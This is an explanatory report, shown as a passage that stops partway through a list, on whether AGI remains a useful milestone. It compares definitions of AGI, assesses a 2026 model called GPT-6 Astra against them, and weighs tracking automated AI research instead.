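# Is AGI still a useful concept? The case for tracking automated AI research and development instead

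## What the terms mean and what a milestone is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, but people have long used AGI as a milestone, meaning a described level of AI capability or automation that forecasts, plans or rules refer to. They ask when AGI will arrive, what will change once it does, and what governments and companies should have in place by then. Critics now doubt that the term still works as a milestone, because today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. Helen Toner (2026) wrote in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* that it was "time to move on". Some people would switch to "superintelligence", AI far more capable than humans in most or all ways. Others would track how far AI has automated AI research.

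OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which led Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, to describe it as a marketing term. Musser (2026) pointed out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. So nobody can show whether Brockman is right.

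By mid-September leading labs were saying that AI able to improve itself autonomously was near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that around 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The wording of such a request matters because a government preparing for automated research would watch different things from one preparing for AGI, and would probably act at a different time.

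### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race between great powers. He defined the term as AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any part of industry or war. They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud cared whether a machine could do a person's job, such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle.

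He also expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", so he already doubted that the human level would be a natural stopping point. He described AI systems working as engineers to improve themselves and producing an "explosion of intelligence", an idea he connected with the writer Vernor Vinge. The first known paper to use the term AGI therefore also contained a rough version of the milestone that some people now want to use instead.

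Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. The version that did came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he admits that he wasn't especially fond of the term but liked the existing one, "strong AI", less. "Strong AI" implied that every other system, including IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, was "weak AI", which seemed unfair to him, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also acknowledges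 weaknesses in "AGI", since no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a completely clear idea of what intelligence means.

Later accounts disagree about the term's origin. Benjamin Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that Goertzel introduced it around 2007. IBM dates the book to 2007 and credits Legg with suggesting the term. *agi (disambiguation)* credits Goertzel and Legg with coining it in 2002. Separating three events resolves most of the disagreement: Gubrud used the phrase in 1997; Legg suggested it again around 2002, apparently without knowing of Gubrud; and the book then spread it. Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005, but researchers usually cite it as 2007.

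The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, traces the term AGI to 1997 but presents it as a counterpoint to expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. Gubrud's definition from that year makes no such contrast, whereas Goertzel's circle wanted to distinguish general systems from narrow ones.

Narrow AI can do one task or a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. General AI can do a wide range, in the way that one person can learn to catch a ball, do maths and sell things. Researchers adopted the term AGI because they thought their field had focused too much on single tasks and lost sight of its original aim of building broadly capable machines, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Goertzel (2007) complained of "distressingly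 little research" on systems that could reflect on themselves and learn creatively, and attributed this to the difficulty of the work. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, considered the label pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was wasting their time, when many of the "narrow" projects later helped the whole field advance.

A system's generality is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, were general even though they were barely articulate, an example Musser takes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Both qualities come in degrees, so where "AGI" begins is a choice, and most people choose the human level. Goertzel calls that "an arbitrary point", but Todd favors it because AI with a narrower range than ours remains a tool, while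 AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the workforce. However, AI capabilities are jagged. Systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and the competing definitions of AGI treat that unevenness differently.

### Superintelligence and research automation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined "superintelligence" in the same year as Gubrud's paper, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among those fields. He left open whether it would run on a single computer, a network, cultured brain tissue or something else. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner defines it more loosely, as roughly AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways, and she grants that this too is a "fuzzy cloud of a concept". Agüera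 y Arcas thinks many people who say "AGI" today really mean superintelligence.

Research automation is the use of AI to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages. Suppose a team wonders whether training a model on more worked solutions would make it better at maths.

The team first has to think of this idea and choose it over a dozen others. AI can already help with the choice. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

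The next step is designing the experiment, which involves writing and debugging the code and collecting or generating the worked solutions. Coding agents, AI programs that write and test software on request, now do this kind of work routinely.

Then the team runs the experiment. A small test can take little more than starting the program, but a large one has to run across many machines while somebody watches for failures and steps in. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI could help here. Fried reported that by September OpenAI was describing Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reported that an OpenAI employee went further, saying the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. In that account,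 AI systems run the experiments, but humans still direct them.

Last, the team analyses the results. AI systems draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs, and their findings can inform the next round of ideas.

Labs can automate this process to different degrees, from using AI only to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers do everything. A milestone is a chosen point on that scale. The point that gets the most attention is full research automation, at which AI research would continue at close to its usual pace without human researchers, though definitions differ on the exact line. It overlaps with "recursive self-improvement", which Scribner defines as an AI model making improved versions of itself with no human guiding it. People care about full automation mainly because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so effectively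 that progress keeps accelerating.

### What people use a milestone for

Toner names two main uses for a term like AGI. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and the other is to predict that things will be very different after a certain point. Such a term can also be used in contracts to trigger a rule and in research programmes to set a goal.

Pointing in a direction is the easiest of these. Twenty years ago, listeners understood "AGI" to mean something far beyond a chess program, and the lack of a precise definition hardly mattered. Toner thinks "superintelligence" can serve the same purpose today because it is still far enough away.

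Bostrom argued in 1997 that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. To score either prediction, people have to know what would make it true. They also need to know why the event matters, so Toner advises anyone predicting a phase change to name the specific milestone that would cause it.

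A trigger is a milestone in a contract, company rule or law that brings a duty or right into effect when it is reached. A vague trigger does real damage because the parties may profit from opposite readings of it. OpenAI and Microsoft once tied part of their partnership to AGI, and the AI Now Institute cites a report that they defined it as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's Greg Brockman says AGI is no longer a contractual trigger. Legislators face a similar problem. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

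A research goal can tolerate a vaguer term. Goertzel and his colleagues built a community and a series of conferences around the term AGI, though he recognized its flaws. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. That ambiguity is acceptable in a company's mission statement, but not in a contract. Among critics, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan", and the AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing into computing infrastructure. They may well be right, but a term's success in raising money is no reason for forecasters or legislators to keep using it.

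Comparing AGI, superintelligence and research automation requires a standard that does not favour any of them from the start. This report uses the following four tests, which do not come from any published source.

1. Do people agree on it? Two informed people looking at the same evidence should usually reach the same verdict on whether AI has passed the milestone.
2. Can people observe it? The evidence has to exist, and it has to reach those who need it. Anyone with a subscription can try a released model, but few outsiders can see how a lab does its research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might share some measures only with auditors or key government officials.
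3. Does something important follow from it? Passing the milestone should change what people ought to expect or do.
4. Does it give warning in time? Institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, as Chan and colleagues note, so a milestone that arrives together with its consequences comes too late to prepare for them.

A term can pass one of these tests in a way that makes it fail another. "Transformative AI", which the researcher Holden Karnofsky defined as AI capable of causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution, passes the third test by definition. But Todd objects that the definition doesn't identify which systems will be transformative, so it gives little warning. A term used as a direction needs to pass almost none of the tests, while one used as a trigger needs to pass those for agreement and observation above all, and usually the one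 for warning as well.

The result of the fourth test depends partly on whether AI reaches the human level before it starts to improve itself. Gubrud assumed it would, in which case AGI would be a warning of an intelligence explosion. Todd thinks AI could automate its own research before it can do most other jobs. If he is right, anyone waiting for AGI would get that warning after the acceleration had begun.

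## Why definitions of AGI now give different answers

Depending on which main definition you use, an AI counts as AGI if it can do most paid work, match people across the range of mental abilities, learn new skills as efficiently as people do, or finish a fixed list of hard tasks. For a long time nobody needed to choose between these definitions, because no AI came close to meeting any of them. Now GPT-6 Astra meets some definitions and probably doesn't meet others, and nobody has tested it against several of them.

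### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so nobody has to settle whether it thinks or understands. But Toner quotes another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or money.

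"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the charter's wording has two problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once someone uses it, so a law against AI doctors could postpone AGI, as the charter defines it, without changing the AI. The paper proposes calling a system AGI once it has shown that it can do the work, whether or not anyone allows it to.

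The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company didn't intend to include physical work. But readers could still disagree about whether a system that had automated every office job but couldn't do manual work would meet the definition.

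Definitions based on profit do worse. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being intelligent. He also rejects counting displaced jobs, because that mixes facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition. His complaint is fair for someone who studies minds, but a finance ministry planning for unemployment might want a measure that includes both.

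### Breadth of ability

Morris and colleagues proposed a framework that rates AI separately on generality and on performance (how well it does tasks compared with people). An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the top two levels as "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman", for a system that outperforms everyone.

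Morris and colleagues rate a general AI system at a given level only if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, they judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, so they rated the models Emerging overall. According to Todd, a 2025 update of their paper left AI at that level.

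Morris and colleagues also place rival definitions of AGI on their scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, since they could do a wide range of things that nobody had specifically trained them to do. That view fits the Emerging level. Many older definitions, including that of Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, fit Competent. OpenAI's charter fits Virtuoso, which is two levels above Competent, so a system could meet Legg's definition without meeting OpenAI's.

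The framework has no standard benchmark, and the paper that proposed it says that nobody can classify a system unambiguously without one. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) began to fill this gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, memory, attention and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Evaluators would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, and plot where the system falls in the human distribution. But many of these tasks don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and concluded that existing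 benchmarks could not reliably support this evaluation.

The two Google DeepMind papers also compare AI with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the relevant skill, so AI's coding is compared with that of human programmers. The newer paper, by Burnell and colleagues, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of them can't program, so its standard for coding is far lower.

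*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines AGI with a numerical score. The paper, which has more than 30 authors, including Marcus, sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its scoring follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different ability tests and working out statistically which abilities cluster together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and assigns 10 points to each, so 100 points means AGI.

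Each ability breaks down into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what somebody else believes), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. A human tester judges whether the AI can do example tasks. For long-term memory, the tester might ask the AI to summarise the ending of a novel draft it read the day before.

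| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

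The total more than doubled in two years, but neither model earned any points for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be badly impaired by forgetting everything between conversations. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and they acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Marcus is more critical of the result than his co-authors. He calls some of the decisions behind it fairly arbitrary and points out that developers can game benchmarks.

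Workarounds make it harder to decide whether a system qualifies as AGI. Developers compensate for a model's missing memory by giving it enormous amounts of text at the start of each task, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and give no credit for them, because they want to measure the model's own cognitive abilities. An employer would mostly care whether the work got done, so the same system can fall short of their definition and still meet one based on job performance.

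In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Theirs is the only definition that yields a single number, but by August 2026 their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, despite rapid progress in the meantime.

### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills that its training didn't cover. He thinks tests of what a system can already do don't measure this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can give a system skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Similarly, a student who has memorised ten years of past papers may get full marks but struggle when the syllabus changes.

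ARC Prize, which runs the series of tests that Chollet began, turns this into a definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle-solving talent, and found that people could solve all of them. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the players who finished. An AI that finishes a level by trying everything uses far more actions than the median player.

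This kind of definition doesn't count accumulated knowledge, which is language models' greatest strength. A system that knew all of medicine and law but needed a thousand attempts to learn a simple game would be far from AGI by Chollet's definition, though an employer might consider it close.

### Lists of tasks

AGI can also be defined without theory, by naming tasks that a machine must complete. Such proposals go back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. Morris and colleagues think that modern language models pass some versions of the test, and that it mostly shows how easy people are to fool. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should have to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money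 into $1 million within several months.

Marcus set out five tasks in 2022: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on a list of ten tasks. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

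A list like this is easy to understand, and people can see in advance what would change its authors' minds. Morris and colleagues object that passing the five-task version doesn't show that a system is AGI, although failing may show that it isn't. Someone also has to choose the tasks, and developers can then aim for them. Allowing two failures in ten helps a little, since one badly chosen task no longer decides the result.

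### How the definitions came apart

Toner begins the case against the term by imagining that AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. The first AI able to do most jobs would also have been able to learn quickly, remember what it had learned and do everything on Marcus's list. AI would have met all the definitions at about the same time, so nobody would have cared much about the wording.

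AI has improved unevenly, and its capabilities are now jagged. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who can win a medal at the mathematics Olympiad can nearly always hire someone to paint a bathroom. Todd wrote in early 2026, before Astra, that AI could read more languages than any human and answer expert questions in science, but was worse than almost everyone at managing a project over several days or noticing a scam. The best models could not play Pokémon as well as a child. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* are similarly uneven, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think that models do well where they can draw on vast training data and badly where they lack a basic cognitive ability.

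A system can meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered their definition met in 2023, but three years later no AI met the definition that requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

The definitions also treat uneven abilities differently, which widens the disagreement between them. Consider a system that excels at everything except long-term memory. Under the Levels of AGI, it could still rank as an Expert if most tasks don't depend on that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90 points. Burnell and colleagues require all ten faculties before calling a system as general as a person, so it would fall short. Whether it passed the charter's test would depend on how many employers could accept a worker that had to reread its files every day.

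Toner's final step is to argue that "AGI" used to give listeners roughly the same idea, but now gives them different ones because the best systems meet some definitions but not others. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, with some tools attached. Another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a working copy of the human brain, consciousness included. Toner dates the problem to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general but not at the human level. Since then, serious people have announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away.

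The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares progress towards AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head for "the Bay Area", because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose all lie in the same direction. Near the end of the drive, the driver has to choose a city. The analogy explains why confusion about AGI has grown as AI has improved. On this view, AGI is still a meaningful concept, and a system that meets one of its definitions has achieved something real.

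Toner's argument also depends on AI meeting the main definitions of AGI at substantially different times, which may not happen. In the comparison, San Francisco and San Jose are about an hour apart, so a driver who names the wrong one hasn't lost much. Similarly, if AI met all the main definitions within a year or so of each other, the choice between them would matter less, however jagged the path. Some gaps close quickly. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and in September Astra scored 62.7% on the harder of two setups. But Todd reports that Toner expects AI to remain extremely jagged long into the period when it transforms society, and scores for long-term memory stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Three years have also passed since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, which is already a long time for policymakers.

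### The case of GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman was enthusiastic but imprecise about AGI at the launch of Astra. Fried reports that he told journalists "I think it might be about this model" when discussing the arrival of AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Five days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such announcement of the year, and the earlier one had rested on the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips of the kind Nvidia makes, so Huang has an obvious interest in the conclusion. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask how he defines AGI.

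AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had compared Astra's published results with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the decades, and then makes that comparison. The society, which belongs to the research community that first adopted the term, found no generally accepted test for AGI. It also found that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on a number of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

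Marcus had replied to Brockman on the day of the launch. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it built symbolic models of unfamiliar games, since he has argued for that approach for nearly a decade. But he did not accept success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and he expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

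#### Astra as a learner

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence for calling Astra AGI. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and lets the AI carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in an adapted setup, where the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work.

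Changing the setup affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted version, well above its best result in the standard one. Burnell and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem. They wrote that if evaluators test a whole system rather than the model alone, the intelligence they attribute to the model depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

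ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and Astra doesn't meet that standard. But human players keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably closer to what the human testers did. The two setups suit different purposes, and ARC Prize now reports both.

In the adapted setup, Astra also learned with fewer actions than people, using fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this efficiency to remain a dividing line between humans and AI. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" still depends on what one counts, which the definition doesn't specify. Astra was far more expensive than people. The standard run cost about $26,000, while human players received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed,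 would also count training, which required far more reading than a person does. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

#### Astra as a worker

Nobody has tested Astra on most economically valuable work, and it is hard to see how anyone could without employing it. The available results, which OpenAI published, are from narrower benchmarks. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of work tasks. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

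The gap between 97.6% and 41.4% isn't a reliable measure of jaggedness, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. AutomationBench's tasks may be harder relative to the state of AI, and a human office worker might not get full marks either. Burnell and colleagues criticize this lack of solid human comparisons. The scores are better evidence about whether AI can outperform people at most work, since a system that fails more than half of a set of work tasks doesn't look ready to do so.

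Astra is less reliable on longer tasks. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Few employers would accept even 80%. The article also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before Astra's release, so this is evidence about an earlier system, but running a shop takes the kind of judgement a system needs to be "autonomous" in the charter's sense, and benchmarks rarely test it.

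#### Astra as a mind

There is little evidence on whether Astra meets the definitions based on cognitive breadth. Levels of AGI still has no standard test, Google DeepMind's new evaluations are not finished, and Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra. On their scale, Astra would probably earn the point GPT-5 missed for inferring an unstated rule, because ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar skill. Memory is more doubtful. Huxiu notes that Astra invented an efficient shorthand for each game and then discarded it, carrying nothing over to the next task. If Astra generally works this way, it would struggle to earn the 10 points for long-term memory storage.

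Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a reservation, but matching a skilled person at greater speed comes close to meeting many definitions of AGI, at least in the kind of work Goertzel gave it.

It is also somewhat unclear which system to judge. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems. Still, Astra's part closely resembles turning a proof into symbolic form, one of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list, although he would want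 to see this done for proofs in general, not just one.

The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Definition | What counts as success | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | A wide range of tasks beyond those it trained for | Language models of 2023 already qualified | Met |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OSWorld 2.0: 72.6%; AutomationBench: 41.4%; no test of most work | Probably not met |
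| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No test run; no standard test exists | Open |
| Ten-ability score | 100 points | No score published; GPT-5 had 57 | Open |
| Efficient skill learning | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted | Met for these games in the adapted setup; open in general |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | At least eight of ten | No test run on the full list | Not shown |

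People who use different definitions of AGI will go on disagreeing about whether it has arrived after AI has met some of those definitions, and the last holdouts may be using one that nobody else cares about. Continued disagreement therefore doesn't show that AGI has not arrived, as Huxiu concludes it does on the grounds that the argument would be over if AI had crossed the threshold.

Later models have come close to Astra's best score or slightly exceeded it. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either setup, and not all of these come from the standard one. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it is now exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

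## Arguments for dropping AGI as a milestone, and for keeping it

If everyone agreed to define AGI by the ten-ability score, the argument over whether it had arrived would end once a model earned all 100 points. Some critics would still want to drop the term, because their objections don't depend on the definition.

### Does any threshold matter?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that no level of AI capability has special significance, because AI changes the economy only as people adopt it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides this process into four stages. Models improve, companies build products on them, early users work out what the products are good for, and organisations then rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades,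 and he thinks it has barely begun even in software engineering.

Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and leaving everything else as it was, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn that they could send electric power wherever they wanted it and lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. That also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Nobody could have predicted when this would happen by testing generators, and Narayanan thinks testing models is no better a way to predict when AI will transform the economy.

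He therefore rejects the comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project, in which the first country to finish wins. He even agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, which would mean that hardly anyone noticed when the world passed that milestone. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving any further.

There is decent evidence that use lags behind capability. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan citing Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, were using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan's team also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of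 tasks, a company can hand it those tasks, but if it might fail unpredictably at any task, it is close to useless for automation.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. This isn't a very strong reply, because a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without the hospital changing how it is organised. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

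The group has a better argument about AI companies themselves. These companies face little regulation, employ the most skilled users of AI anywhere, and have few obstacles to using a new model as soon as it works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the company's staff changed the way they code. From 2023 they pasted short snippets of code from chatbots into text editors, and by 2025–2026 agents were writing entire files. If AI can speed up AI research, a lab could go through several generations of models before the average hospital finishes its first AI pilot.

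In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, said she worried most about a world in which companies apply AI almost exclusively to more research and everyone else feels the effects late and suddenly. She also noticed that they were asking different questions. One was when AI will replace the last human worker, which depends on the most conservative employers. The other was when AI will first have explosive consequences, for which a single adopter is enough.

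Narayanan replied that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. But Cotra then asked him to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding that AI systems had reached the level of team leads, handled procurement decisions and moved significant amounts of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. So part of the disagreement is about facts, most of which are held by the companies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both sides wrote together for Asterisk, says the *AI 2027* side expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, so the disagreement isn't about a sudden jump.

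If Cotra and the AI Futures Project are right, at least one threshold does matter, but it is the ability to do AI research rather than AGI. An AI that could do almost everything people do could presumably do AI research too, as Todd says, so the arrival of AGI in this demanding sense would still be very important news. We would learn much less from the absence of AGI, since AI may be able to do AI research before it can do most other jobs.

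### Six traps for researchers

Scientists also use AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think it aggravates six problems that AI research already has, which they call traps.

1. **Illusion of consensus.** People who share a word assume that they share a goal. News stories and company publicity report progress towards "AGI" without asking which kind, so nobody has to argue about what the field should be trying to build.
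2. **Supercharging bad science.** Vague goals encourage claims that nobody can refute. One group of researchers described a model that could link specific objects with their wider visual context as showing "imagination", a colloquial word that may have little to do with what people do when they imagine.
3. **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers present a choice about values as a technical matter. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, sounds like pure mathematics. But calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable.
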